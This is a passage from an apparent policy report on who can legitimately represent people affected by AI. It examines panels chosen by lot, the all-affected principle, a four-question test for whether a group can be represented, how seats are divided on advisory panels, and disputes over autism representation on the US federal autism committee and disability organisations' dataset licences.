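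Over-sampling gives up much of the argument for choosing by lot, because somebody must again decide in advance which groups matter. The ten places are effectively reserved seats. A pollster who over-samples a group can later scale its answers back to their true weight, but nobody can do that with a conversation, so the organisers are deliberately giving the group a larger say. They also need a way to find its members, and a tenant who doesn't know that a program scored her can't report it on a form.

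With selection by lot, a governor still can't choose among the candidates, as Louisiana's does, and a parent can't take a place meant for her adult son. For a group with no organisation of its own, a reserved seat filled by lot may be the best kind available.

### A panel with no members

A self-advocate could accept all of the arithmetic and still object that the group should pick its own speaker, which is the slogan's second claim. A woman with an intellectual disability who joins a panel because a computer drew her name has no mandate from other disabled people. They can't question her about what she said or replace her if she said it badly.

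She may also struggle to say it. Many self-advocates have worked out their opinions by talking to one another for years, whereas a panellist arrives alone among 99 strangers. Turning her briefing into Easy Read may also take five weeks.

A panel chosen by lot disbands after making its recommendations. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience* describes one that finished its work in its third session. If the authority ignores a recommendation, the former members have no office, staff or budget to help them complain. Legal Aid of Arkansas, by contrast, is a permanent office and could keep contesting care cuts for years. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* makes the related criticism that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on temporary panels and too little on the lasting publics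 that shape how people act together.

Supporters of selection by lot reply that organisations go wrong because they are permanent. Leaders stay for years, get to know the officials, depend on grants and may come to want things that their members don't. Claudia Chwalisz, who founded DemocracyNext, told the Denizen podcast that assembly members can't be re-elected, so they have no campaign to finance and less reason to please lobbyists. Selection by lot also stops a movement's leaders from packing a panel with their allies. This matters to disabled people who disagree with, or have never heard of, the organisations that claim to speak for them.

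The reply holds for leaders, but whoever runs the panel can still steer it. Anthropic wrote the 21 statements that opened its exercise and decided which of the public's principles to keep. OpenAI chose the prompts. Stanford's use of outside reviewers for its briefing does protect against this, but the companies still decided what to do with the results.

A permanent assembly with changing members would deal with part of the objection. *Participatory AI* (Davies, Colom and colleagues, 2025) cites the one in Paris, which can propose legislation and monitor the city's policies, possibly including its use of AI. Its members still answer to nobody in particular, whereas an organisation of disabled people answers to its members and could do the part of the work that a panel can't. For example, if a panel decided how large a gap in scores should count as a fault in a hiring test, the organisation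 could check two years later whether the standards committee had written that figure into its draft.

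## Whether AI users are a group that anyone can represent

An organisation can answer to its members only if it can identify them. Disabled people's organisations usually can, but it is much less clear who would belong to an organisation of AI users or what they would want it to say. The comparison with self-advocacy may fail for this reason.

### A billion people with little in common

The residents of a long-stay hospital lived under one authority, so they all knew who was responsible if supper was bad. They also saw one another every day.

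AI users have no such common life. ChatGPT alone had about 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes these users as increasingly global and diverse. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), 31.3% of working-age people in the United States use AI, compared with 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates.

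People who use AI for the same broad purpose can have very different amounts at stake. OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard analysed 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to July 2025, and Tech Digest reported that 77% of use fell into three categories: seeking information, practical guidance and writing. The "practical guidance" category alone could cover both a lentil recipe and advice on fighting an eviction.

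Users can also want opposite things from the same system. A nurse who asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous wants a number, while the father of a depressed teenager wants the chatbot to withhold it. A seat "for AI users" would have to go to one of them or to someone who hadn't thought about either problem.

On this argument, self-advocacy worked because an institution had already made its residents into a group, and nothing has done the same for AI users.

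### Disabled people were never alike either

Disabled people differ enormously too. The introduction to Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) says the standard is urgent because of this diversity and because AI systems favour statistical averages.

The standard calls the resulting harm "statistical discrimination" and distinguishes it from ordinary bias in data. Suppose a company trains a video-interview program on 1,000 applicants, and one in a thousand people has a particular speech impairment. If the data were proportional, one of those applicants would have the impairment. The program would still learn almost everything from the other 999, and could misjudge the next applicant with that impairment. Someone with a different rare impairment could have the same complaint, even though the two applicants are no more like each other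 than they are like the average applicant.

The objection also makes the residents' history sound easier than it was, since they became an organised group only after years of work, much of it with outside help.

They had a common position from the start. Iris Marion Young, an American political philosopher, explained the difference in a 1994 essay on whether women form a group, using an example from Jean-Paul Sartre. People waiting at a bus stop may share no trait, belief or purpose, but they all depend on the same bus. Sartre called such a collection a series. If the bus doesn't come, they may complain to one another and send somebody to call the company, and then they are becoming a group in the fuller sense.

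*Inclusion and Democracy* (2000) argues that many social groups exist because of how laws, jobs and institutions place people in relation to others, and that their members need not share a common nature. People in similar positions tend to share a perspective, meaning the experiences and questions they start from, but they may still reach opposite conclusions. A man with Down's syndrome and a woman with epilepsy in the same hospital might have agreed about very little, but both knew what it was like to have the same staff decide when they ate and whether they could leave.

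This is a good answer to the claim that a group must be uniform. It doesn't show that AI users have a common position, but they don't need one on most of the matters where they differ. A hospital kitchen cooked one supper for everyone, while a chatbot can give a programmer a technical answer and somebody else a simple one. Users need a joint decision only where one rule has to cover them all, such as a rule on how long the company keeps their conversations. The painkiller question also needs a single rule, because the chatbot can't reliably tell the nurse from the teenager.

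### Everyone whom a decision affects

Philosophers call the idea behind the slogan the all-affected principle: everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to a basic intuition about what democracy is for: people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, and without one they are at the mercy of forces they barely control. *The Right to AI* (2025) applies similar reasoning to systems that influence who gets a loan or a university place, and argues that citizens should be able to deliberate on how such systems use data, what goals they are given and how people can seek redress.

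The principle is old and has always been awkward to apply. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) quotes a maxim from the Roman law collected under Justinian, that what touches all similarly must be approved by all. It also recounts the views of the political scientist Robert Dahl, who thought the principle was very likely the best general rule of inclusion anyone would find, but had doubts about it. He saw that it might give three residents of a city a vote on schools but not on zoning, or the reverse, and that it might give people who pay more tax a bigger say. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that the friend's own people should vote in American elections.

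Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), accepted the conclusion that Dahl found troubling. Goodin began with a circular problem, which is that people can't vote on who may vote until they know who may vote on that question. Giving a vote to everyone the decision actually affects doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a town votes on whether to build a data centre that would drain a river in the next valley. The valley's residents are affected, and so have a claim to vote, only if the town approves the data centre. Nobody can know whether it will until the vote is over, and the result may depend on whether those residents took part.

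Goodin's solution is to include everyone a decision might affect, whatever its outcome. But voters can also change the agenda, so the number of people with a claim to a vote keeps growing. He concludes that this principle would give virtually everyone in the world a vote on virtually everything. By this reasoning, "AI users" would be too narrow a group for decisions at a big AI company, since those decisions might affect almost anybody.

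*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, and concludes that under this reading the principle can't define the boundaries of a decision-making group, which was its original purpose. A committee with six seats needs boundaries, so the criticism is decisive here unless a narrower version of the principle can withstand it.

Goodin has since offered a more usable approach. In his chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), he argues that it made sense to define electorates by territory because people who lived near one another used to have the most frequent, wide-ranging, deep and certain dealings. Those dealings were the reason for them to decide things together, and distance was only a convenient sign of them. People now affect strangers across the world, so he would extend the vote to distant people whose dealings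 with a state are strong enough. If only some of its laws affect them in this way, they might vote on those laws alone.

Similarly, sharing a hospital building was a sign that residents lived under the same power, and it also helped them meet. But scoring software can put a thousand tenants under one set of rules without any of them learning that the others exist.

*Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* argues that the principle's defenders leave unclear what is wrong with being affected. If a translator loses a client to a rival who does better work, the client's choice has hurt her, but few people would say she deserved a vote on it. Her case is different if the agency she depends on installs software to set her rates and drops her when she complains. Sean Gray, as Fung and Gray explain, thinks influence should track power, so that people can protect themselves from domination.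 A related view, the all-subjected principle, gives a say to everyone under an authority's binding rules.

Both alternatives fit the history of self-advocacy better than the all-affected principle does, because hospital staff had power over residents rather than merely affecting them. Both also give AI subjects, such as a tenant scored by a letting agency, a stronger claim to representation than AI users.

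Even after somebody settles who belongs to a group, its members' unequal stakes remain a problem. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* compares rules for weighting votes. Under one rule, a person's vote counts in proportion to how much the decision affects her compared with others. A home care recipient's vote on care hours would then count far more than a taxpayer's, but some official would have to measure how much each stood to lose.

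Another rule, proposed by Goodin and Tanasoca, gives everyone the same total voting power to spread over many decisions. Suppose there are ten decisions and each person has 100 points. The recipient might put 80 on home care, while the taxpayer puts ten on each decision. The recipient would then have eight times the taxpayer's voting power on home care, but only 20 points for the other nine decisions. This rule needs no official measurement, but it helps only people who know what is being decided. A tenant who has never heard of the scoring program would put her points on something else.

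Fung and Gray also describe a more modest use of the all-affected principle, as a tripwire. If a decision harms someone's important interests and she has no influence over it, that is a reason to investigate, though another theory may better explain what is wrong. This use seems about right for AI, because the principle is good for revealing that people have been left out but isn't enough to decide who should represent them.

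### Four questions to ask about a group

The test below is this report's own analysis. It lists separately the things that an institution supplied together, adds the accountability that self-advocates had to build, and checks which of these a given group has.

1. **Is there a common decision-maker?** One body must be able to change the thing that the group objects to.
2. **Is there a shared stake?** The decision must affect something important to all the members, though they may disagree about the answer.
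3. **Is there a way to find the members?** They must be able to contact one another, or somebody must be able to contact them.
4. **Is there an organisation they can hold to account?** Members must be able to choose its leaders, question them and remove them.

Four of the five cases fit in one row each. The case of people who never use AI takes two, because AI can affect them in very different ways.

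| Group | Common decision-maker | Shared stake | Way to find the members | Accountable organisation | The analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit claimants scored by an algorithm | The agency | Care or income | The agency's records | In some places | Holds |
| Workers managed by software | The employer | Pay, shifts and pace | Easy on one site, harder for drivers | A union, if they have one | Holds with a union, weakens without |
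| People who label training data | Divided between contractor and AI company | Pay and conditions | The contractor's records | Hard to build across countries | Weakens |
| General chatbot users | The company, but users can leave | Only on a few questions | The company's accounts | None for users as a whole | Breaks |
| Non-users who live near a data centre | The council, for planning permission | Noise, water, jobs and tax | They are neighbours | Residents' groups | Holds |
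| Non-users who lose work as customers turn to AI | None | Income | Through their trade | Sometimes a trade association | Breaks |

**Benefit claimants** come closest to the original case. In Arkansas, the state had the power to drop the formula, which governed care for both recipients and people on the waiting list. The state also had everyone's address, while Legal Aid depended on people like Bradley Ledgerwood to call. The state could have named an independent organisation in each decision letter at almost no cost. Accountability was the weak point, because Legal Aid answered to its clients and the thousands of other recipients had no vote on what it argued.

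When claimants have no organisation of their own, professionals are likely to speak for them. Sharvari Bondre, writing for the Technical University of Munich's institute for AI ethics, describes research on job placement in Danish municipalities. According to Bondre, data scientists assumed that the task was to build algorithms that profiled individuals, while caseworkers thought the problem was contradictions in how the service was organised. The caseworkers knew the service and may well have been right. But they were staff, and an unemployed person might have identified a different problem, possibly with the caseworkers themselves.

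**Workers managed by software** may fit the self-advocacy model better than hospital residents did. A warehouse has one employer, its staff meet every day, and a union lets them vote for their representatives. Fung and Gray note that a worker with a union is likely to have more influence over pay and conditions than one without. Negotiating with the employer can change the software's settings, such as how long a packer may pause before it records a delay, but may not change its design if the employer bought it from another company. Delivery drivers also have one company making decisions about their work, but they may never meet. The company can contact every driver through its app, so it could let an independent drivers' association use the app to message them all.

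People who label training data tag images, rate a chatbot's answers or screen disturbing material so that a model can learn from their judgments. Some AI projects describe this work as public participation. Bondre, drawing on earlier research, calls this "participant washing" and points out that the work depends on underpaid labour, often in poorer countries. These workers do help to shape the model, but only by following instructions that somebody else wrote.

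Power over the labeller's job is divided between the contractor and the AI company. If she asks for better pay, the contractor can say that the AI company sets the price, and the AI company can say that she isn't its employee, so a seat at only one of them may achieve little. A seat at the AI company would be most useful on questions that labellers understand unusually well, such as which instructions are too vague to follow consistently.

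**General chatbot users** have a common decision-maker, since one company sets the rules for all of ChatGPT, but they mostly lack a shared stake. Occasionally one appears, as when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025. Many users protested, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. Like Sartre's passengers when the bus fails to come, these users had a shared reason to act. But they were a small and unusually attached minority, and their success gave them no standing to speak for everybody else on other matters, such as the painkiller question.

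General-purpose models make representation harder still because they are built to work for everyone. Bondre considers it practically impossible for any one affected community to shape them meaningfully. Developers can train a model further to fit a community's needs, but the adapted model can inherit the original's biases. Developers also have little incentive to share control.

A narrower group of users can still pass the whole test. Blind people who rely on an app to describe their post, their medicine bottles and the street ahead have one company to deal with. They have a great deal to lose if an update makes the descriptions worse, and they may find it hard to switch. They also run their own organisations, some of which are older than the computer industry. These could fill a seat on the app's advisory panel with someone who represents an identifiable group, which a representative of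 "AI users" would not.

**People who never use AI** are easy to overlook because companies have no accounts for them. Microsoft estimates that only 17.8% of the world's working-age people used AI in the first quarter of 2026. Some non-users live beside data centres, and they satisfy the test very well because they share a local council, can knock on one another's doors, and can elect the officers of a residents' association. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) uses a planning decision about a data centre as an example, and quotes someone who regarded AI as "an energy and a land use discussion". It also notes that a data centre brings jobs and tax revenue, so neighbours will disagree about whether they want it, which is a reason to give them more than one seat.

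An illustrator who gradually loses customers to image generators has a serious stake but no equivalent of the council on which to seek a seat. Her loss results from separate choices by thousands of customers, none of whom could reverse it. She can lobby the legislature, which has the power to offer help or change copyright law, but no body decides whether her customers leave.

The four questions shouldn't carry equal weight. People First began without a national organisation and built one, so a group that lacks an organisation may only need money and time. But funding cannot give a billion chatbot users the same stake, so surveys and panels chosen by lot suit them better for most decisions.

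A dishonest decision-maker could also misuse the test. A letting agency that tells nobody about its scoring program makes rejected tenants impossible to find, and could then claim that no group exists to consult. The tenants have a common decision-maker and a shared stake, but they fail the third question because the agency kept the program secret. The remedy is to require the agency to tell them about it. Until the tenants have an organisation, a regulator could choose one of them by lot to fill a reserved seat.

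### Eighty-one combinations and six seats

Even a group that passes the test contains more kinds of people than a committee has chairs. Suppose a state creates a panel of six to advise on a formula for home care hours. Its officials list four traits that might matter, each with three values:

- **Impairment:** physical, intellectual, or a long-term illness.
- **Position:** receives care, is waiting for it, or has had an application refused.
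- **Age:** under 25, 25 to 64, or 65 and over.
- **Home:** a city, a small town or the countryside.

Four traits with three values each make 81 combinations, and six members can match only six of them, or about 7%. A fifth trait with three values would raise the total to 243. If each seat had to stand for a complete type of person, the panel could not represent everyone.

A less demanding aim is for at least one panel member to have each value on the list. There are 12 values, and every member has four of them. Three carefully chosen people could cover all 12, and six could cover each value twice.

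Some harms arise only when two traits combine, as when a refused applicant lives in the countryside and has no advice centre within reach. Covering every pair of values takes at least nine members, because any two traits have nine possible pairs of values and each person has only one of them. Nine people with the right combinations would be enough to cover every pair across all four traits. Finding them would be difficult, but a panel needs far fewer than 81 seats.

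The decision itself can shorten the list further. Suppose the panel's first task is to advise on how many hours each category of need should receive, and the officials judge that age and home make little difference to this. Impairment matters because the formula may measure some needs badly. Position matters because more hours for current recipients could mean a longer wait for others. The panel could then look like this:

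| | Receives care | Waiting for care | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical impairment | Seat 1 | Seat 2 | |
| Intellectual impairment | | Seat 3 | Seat 4 |
| Long-term illness | Seat 5 | | Seat 6 |

Each impairment has two seats, and so does each position, but three of the nine combinations are empty. A man with an intellectual disability who already receives care would find nobody on the panel who shares both his impairment and his position, but he would find two people who share the first and two who share the second. Having two seats for each also fits Mansbridge's point that one representative is seldom enough.

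The right way to divide people into groups changes with the agenda. If the state next proposed to assess people by video call, speech impairments and poor internet connections would matter more than anyone's place on the waiting list. The panel could keep four permanent seats and fill two for each new topic. The members in those two seats would need more preparation because they would lack the experience that made long-serving committee members effective in Europe, but replacing the whole panel every time would be worse.

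### Who decides which differences count

When the officials in this example dropped "home" from the list, they removed the panel seat from which a rural woman could have objected to the formula. She might live at the end of a dirt road and have a carer whose paid hours include the drive, so that 30 hours on paper gives her 24 hours of help. In her view, the formula does treat the countryside differently.

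Officials may also leave out a division because it embarrasses them. An agency would probably prefer a panel without refused applicants, who have the most reason to attack its decisions.

One alternative is to let people put themselves forward. *Deciding how to respond* (2025), a framework for policymakers, says affected parties should identify themselves in response to an open invitation and should not work for the organisations developing the system. It also calls for interpreters who can explain technical points and help convey what affected people say. An open invitation would give the woman on the dirt road a chance to raise a difference nobody had listed. But it reaches only people who hear about it, and Bondre warns that educated, technically confident participants often dominate such projects because they are the easiest to recruit.

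Affected people can do more if they join before the categories are defined. Bondre describes a project on monitoring feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. The researchers designed the data sets and models with activists who were already recording such killings, and one question they examined was whom the definition of feminicide should include. A definition that left out some victims would have removed them from the data, and giving affected people a committee seat later could not easily have put them back. The activists were not the victims, so they were still speaking for others, but they influenced who was counted in the group as well as the software.

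No procedure avoids Goodin's circle completely, because somebody has to choose the people who choose the categories. A practical body can start with a provisional list and make it easy to challenge. Paragraph 19 of the UN committee's general comment puts the burden of proof on the authority, and a panel could apply the same rule to its own seats. The agency would publish the divisions it had used and those it had rejected, organisations of claimants could object, and the agency would have to justify each omission. Because the agency has the carers' timesheets, it would have to show that travel time makes no real difference to rural care or give rural recipients a seat. The woman on the dirt road would not need to prove that travel time cuts rural care across the whole state.

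## Who speaks for people who need help to speak, or who disagree

Seat 3 on the imagined home care panel is reserved for someone with an intellectual impairment who is waiting for care. Suppose the two eligible people are a man who chairs his local People First group and a woman who doesn't speak and needs somebody with her day and night. The man could do the job with some preparation. The woman's mother says he knows nothing about her daughter's life, and asks to take the seat herself. American autism organisations have argued for years over this kind of choice.

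### The parents' case and the self-advocates' case

Autism is a lifelong difference in how people communicate, respond to sensation and relate to others. Autistic people include some with law degrees and some who never learn to speak. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN), run by autistic people, campaigns on behalf of all of them.

Many parents of autistic people with very high support needs reject that claim. In comments to a federal committee in January 2022, collected by the National Council on Severe Autism (NCSA), Jane McCready wrote that her son's voice was "twice lost", first because he can communicate only at a basic level and again because articulate autistic people were pushing her off the platform. Other parents described adult children who injure themselves and have no day programme or home willing to take responsibility for them. Alison Singer, president of the Autism Science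 Foundation and mother of an autistic daughter, said most parents she heard from were terrified of what would happen after they died.

Singer wanted the government to adopt the term "profound autism" for people who have an intellectual disability, speak little or not at all, and are likely to need round-the-clock support. She had helped write the *Lancet* report that introduced the term. She thought a separate name would stop service providers and researchers from overlooking this group.

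ASAN (2026) objects that the label "profound autism" sorts autistic people into those "too disabled" to live in the community and those not disabled enough to get help. In *Profound Concerns about “Profound Autism”*, Kapp (2023) adds that people who speak very little can communicate, especially with a responsive partner, and can advocate for themselves. On this view, the label can give others an excuse to stop listening to them.

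The quarrel has practical consequences. A mother who can't find a residential placement wants more placements, while the self-advocacy movement set out to close institutions and distrusts anything that resembles one. Each side also has knowledge the other lacks. An autistic lawyer may know from experience how unbearable a noisy room can become, but she has never needed someone to keep her from running into traffic. The mother has dealt with that danger every day for twenty years, but as a caregiver, and she has her own exhaustion and fear to consider.

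### Claiming a whole group and asking part of it

Lutz, McCoy, Liu and Sisti, at the University of Pennsylvania, tried to set a standard for both sides. They defined "partial representation" as claiming to represent a group while properly engaging with only some of it, as Lutz (2020) explains in *When Autism Advocacy Is "Partial"*. A body of articulate autistic adults would fail this standard if it opposed residential centres on behalf of all autistic people without involving those who need constant care. So would a parents' group that demanded a cure for autism without asking autistic adults whether they wanted one.

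The four writers worried that policy may suit only the people whom the advocates consulted, and that those left out may come to seem as if they don't belong to the group. The definition suggests that advocates can avoid this by consulting more widely or by claiming to speak for fewer people. The second option resembles the UN committee's rule that an umbrella organisation may speak only for its members.

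Critics replied that this made both sides look equally guilty. Their complaint is reasonable because parents often already control an adult child's home, money and legal decisions, and a parents' group that overstates whom it speaks for adds to that power. An autistic-led group doesn't have this control over the people it overlooks, but that doesn't make it any better at representing a non-speaking man it has never consulted.

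Bioethics Today's *Meaningful Fissures* questions whether the split needs mending, arguing that separate agendas fit how people live with autism, since different diagnoses lead to different expectations, needs and access to help. *Additional Challenges to fair representation*, by an autistic writer, accepts the four writers' specific proposals but argues that fair representation faces further obstacles. Lutz has a son with high support needs, so she is a party to the dispute. Her test is still useful because an official can apply it without deciding who is right about autism. The official only has to ask an organisation whom it consulted and whom it claims to speak for.

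### Twenty-one new members

The Interagency Autism Coordinating Committee, which heard the parents' comments in 2022, advises the US health secretary and draws up a plan for federal autism research. Under the U.S. Code, the secretary must appoint between a third and half of its members from outside the federal government. These must include at least three people with an autism diagnosis, three parents or guardians, and three representatives of leading research, advocacy or service organisations. The minimum for each category rose from one to two in 2014 and to three in 2019.

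In July 2021, seven of the federal autism committee's 22 public members were autistic, according to The Transmitter's *Federal autism committee names new members*. Sam Crane, then ASAN's legal director and a member herself, said that one of the new members typed instead of speaking and another had an intellectual disability. Singer urged this committee to add more parents of people with profound autism. She wanted one such parent for every "high functioning" adult on the committee, and cited an estimate that up to 48% of autistic people fit the new definition of profound autism.

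In January 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., replaced all the public members. Crane said in Disability Scoop's *RFK Jr. Overhauls Federal Autism Panel* (2026) that the number of autistic members had fallen from seven to the legal minimum of three. In The Transmitter's *Latest iteration of U.S. federal autism committee comes under fire* (2026), Dena Gassner, an autistic researcher who served on the previous committee, counted only two. Biographies published by the health department (HHS) support Crane's figure. They describe Elizabeth Bonker, who types to communicate; Caden Larson, who doesn't speak; and Daniel Keely, a high school student diagnosed at three with autism and severe intellectual disabilities. They also list 11 of the 21 new members as parents of autistic people.

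On paper, this met much of what the parents had demanded. More than half of the new members were parents, and none of the three autistic members fitted the description of a privileged, talkative elite. Yet Singer said that an "ideological cult" had hijacked the committee, because several members had promoted the false claim that vaccines cause autism. In February ASAN called the committee illegitimate and said that none of the candidates proposed by several autism organisations had been appointed. Ivanova Smith, a self-advocate from the previous committee, welcomed the new autistic members but feared that the others would focus on causes and cures.

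Kennedy could do this because the law reserves seats by category but lets one official choose who fills them. He seems to have met the quota for autistic members and chosen people whose views he liked.

The committee's procedures made matters worse. At its first public meeting, on 28 April, it recommended that the government adopt "profound autism". ASAN complained that the papers had appeared only the Friday evening before, after the deadline for public comments. The chair, Sylvia Fogel, also a parent, replied that families had waited far too long for action, according to The Transmitter's *‘Slightly unhinged’ federal autism meeting portends unclear research priorities*.

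The committee later approved its research plan. It had received the last 4,100 pages of public comments, nearly half the total, the day before it met. Organisations that often disagree about autism objected together in *While the IACC Strategic Plan Passed, Our Community Remains Deeply Concerned* (Allred, 2026). They said that several committee members had relied on AI summaries instead of reading the comments in full. When a federal member warned that the process shut out people who need longer to take in information, others suggested using AI to read the comments aloud. That might help people who have trouble with print, but it wouldn't give anyone more time to take in the comments.

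Kennedy's critics formed a rival, the Independent Autism Coordinating Committee, in March. It began with only one member who identified as autistic (Michigan Public, 2026). *Independent autism research committee adds 7 members* (Becker's Behavioral Health) reports that it expanded in May, partly to bring in researchers with experience of autism. Lutz sits on it as a parent. The new committee's scientific standards may well be higher, but it started with fewer autistic members than the committee it was set up to challenge.

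### When somebody else holds the letterboard

Several of Kennedy's appointees have ties to groups that promote "spelling to communicate", in which a non-speaking person picks out letters on a board. Mother Jones' *RFK’s Overhauled Autism Committee Is Even Worse Than It Looks* (2026) reports that the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association and other expert bodies see little evidence that it works and warn that the helper, often a parent, may unknowingly shape the message. In an older method, facilitated communication, a helper supports the person's hand, arm or elbow. Studies had largely discredited it by the mid-1990s, according to WHYY's *Pennsylvania researchers, parents are shaping autism science*. In a typical test, researchers showed the person one picture and the helper another, and the typed answer named the helper's picture.

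Parents disagree about this too. Katie Sweeney, a committee member whose adult son has begun to spell, told a meeting that limiting access to spelling meant "erasing identity", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Lutz told the rival committee that she didn't want a single penny to go to spelling. Each woman has a son she describes as profoundly autistic, so a seat for "parents" would not settle the disagreement.

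If a committee accepts words that are really the helper's, it lets someone nobody appointed use an autistic person's seat. If it ignores words that are the member's own, it silences one of the few people there who know what it is like not to speak. Someone who types alone raises no doubt about whose words they are. When a person's method depends on a helper's touch or on a board the helper holds, the committee could offer a private test before the appointment, with questions whose answers the helper doesn't know.

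An AI communication aid that suggests whole sentences may let a member speak much faster, but it may also lead her to accept a fluent one that is only roughly what she meant. She could check for this before a meeting by answering the same questions with and without the suggestions and comparing her answers.

### Is control the right thing to ask for?

Self-advocacy's ideals may exclude some of the people it is meant to include. In *A Narrative Inquiry of Self Advocacy* (Clifford, 2013), a political theorist points out that People First groups describe empowerment as knowing one's rights, making decisions and telling others about them. These take a level of understanding that some people with profound impairments don't have. A movement that values control over one's life so highly has little to offer people who will always depend on others for most decisions.

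Clifford observed a self-advocacy organisation in the southern United States from 2008 to 2010. At one chapter's business meeting, a non-disabled adviser pointed to each line of the agenda and told the chairman what to say. A supervisor whispered the bank balance to an attendant, who whispered it to the treasurer, who called out "Fifty one dollars!" In terms of who was in control, the meeting was close to a sham, but it took place in a restaurant, in view of the other diners, and the members then ate together. The organisation's roughly twenty other chapters met in the homes and workshops where their members lived or worked. Drawing on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, Clifford argues that appearing in public among other people is itself a political act and doesn't require independence.

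This is persuasive about the restaurant but harder to apply to a committee that votes. If the chairman had been voting on a formula for home care hours, the adviser would in effect have cast the vote. Clifford's argument better supports taking part in ways that don't depend on following a document. A team testing a communication aid could watch a man use it for a month and notice that he pushes it away at meals. Somebody would still have to interpret the gesture, and his sister and his support worker might disagree about what it means, so the team should ask both.

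### The people who get into the room

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò has a different worry, which applies even to members who need no help to speak. His 2020 essay *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* discusses the habit of deferring to whoever in a meeting belongs to the most affected group. The group members present have usually passed through schools, jobs and social networks that kept most of their group out. Deferring to them may feel like listening to the worst off, but it often gives more authority to someone who was already doing fairly well.

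Both disabled people's organisations and parents are open to this criticism. HHS's biographies of the parents it appointed mention two MBAs, from Harvard and Cornell, as well as two doctors and several founders of charities. A father who works nights and looks after his daughter by day is much less likely to sit on a federal committee, though he might know more than any of the appointed parents about what happens when a carer doesn't turn up.

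Táíwò wants people to build institutions that get results for those outside the room, rather than have members hold back because of their advantages. He gives the example of Flint, Michigan, where residents worked with outside scientists to prove that their tap water contained lead. Legal Aid played a similar role in Arkansas. Its lawyer didn't share his clients' disabilities, but he could make the formula's designer recalculate a case in court.

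In *Speaking for Others* (2024), the philosopher Wendy Salkin examines unelected spokespeople. She argues that an audience can make someone a group's representative just by treating her as one, even if the group hasn't consented and she doesn't want the role or know she has it. For example, if an AI company invites a blind blogger to comment on a new app and its engineers then tell each other that "blind users are fine with it", the blogger has gained power over blind users who have never heard of her.

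Salkin argues that such power brings duties to the people represented, including to consult them and take their criticism seriously. Yet many informal representatives have no staff or money to consult anyone. The company that created the blogger's influence could pay her to ask other blind people for their views or, at no cost, record that she spoke only for herself.

### Adults who speak for children

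Children's interests reach AI standards committees mainly through organisations that adults run. Beeban Kidron, a film-maker and member of the House of Lords, founded the 5Rights Foundation, one of the non-profit groups that take part in Europe's joint committee on AI. The IEEE, an engineering association, also used the foundation's principles as the basis for a 2021 standard on age-appropriate digital services. By the UN disability committee's test, 5Rights would be an organisation *for* children, like the association that published *We Speak for Them*.

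Leaving children out of negotiations is easier to excuse than leaving out adults, because a nine-year-old can't spend five years negotiating a standard. But under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, a child who can form her own views has the right to express them on matters that affect her, and adults must give them weight according to her age and maturity.

A standard for chatbots that children use would have to settle whether parents may read the conversations. The parents of a seven-year-old have good reason to want this. A 15-year-old who is gay and hasn't told his family has a strong reason to oppose it. An adult organisation could sincerely take either position in the name of children, and neither child could vote it out. A youth panel would help if it published its own opinion alongside the organisation's, but older teenagers would probably do most of the talking, so the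 panel could also end up representing only some children.

### Three organisations and 1,200 photographs

*Terms of Care* (Choksi, Huda and colleagues, 2026) studied how disabled people's representatives make decisions about AI data. It involved three organisations representing people with dwarfism or vision impairments. AI image generators often portray disabled people badly, and under a paid contract each organisation had agreed to assemble 400 captioned photographs that showed its community as it wished to be seen, then release them for others to use in training and testing AI. The study looked at who would set the conditions of release.

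In each organisation this fell mainly to one person, the project lead, who acted as steward of the dataset and made the final decisions about it. Two of the three leads belonged to the disability community they represented. The researchers interviewed each lead for about 90 minutes, taught all three about copyright and licences in a 90-minute webinar, and then spent an hour with each on a worksheet for building a licence.

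The worksheet began with a choice between two standard licences. One lets anybody do anything with the data. The other, CC BY-SA, requires users to credit the source and to release any adapted version on the same terms. All three leads chose CC BY-SA and then added their own conditions:

| Organisation | What its licence allows | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| A Kenyan organisation of people with vision impairments | Research, AI training, better accessibility, socially useful products | Remixing or altering the images, surveillance, pornography, defamation |
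| A second organisation, whose members use WhatsApp to give consent | Media, research, education and AI development, with commercial use under consideration | Facial recognition, military and police use, discriminatory profiling, re-identifying people |
| A large organisation of people with dwarfism | Fair inclusion in portrayals of disability and diversity | Use by the media, for-profit companies, the drug industry or entertainment |

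These licence terms are good evidence for the argument from knowledge, because outsiders would have struggled to write them. The Kenyan lead knew of photographs of disabled people that strangers had turned into jokes, and many of the organisation's members are children. The dwarfism organisation had long refused to let drug companies use its material to market treatments, and it wrote in its licence that members "do not wish to be altered or changed". The licence also names wrestling and circus acts, which a general licence would be unlikely to mention.

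The evidence about consultation is weaker. Choksi and colleagues describe how the organisations usually deal with their members, but don't mention members voting on any of the licences. The second organisation typically uses large group chats to ask members for consent to share their details for a job or a training course. The researchers see this as a sign of trust, though it must be harder to refuse in front of everybody. The dwarfism organisation has an elected board that votes on major questions, a magazine published three times a year and a national conference. Even so, friendships helped decide who joined the conference committee, and the committee had moved registration data to a system that the board couldn't open.

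After the same organisation publicly supported Black Lives Matter, some members objected, others filed complaints, and the organisation put several people on probation. Five years later, some were only beginning to return. Its lead made Salkin's point from the spokesperson's side, saying that people assume any statement represents the entire membership, and she worried about leading her community astray. Most members may well want the ban on drug companies, but it also covers medical research, and parents hoping for a better treatment for a child with dwarfism might have opposed it.

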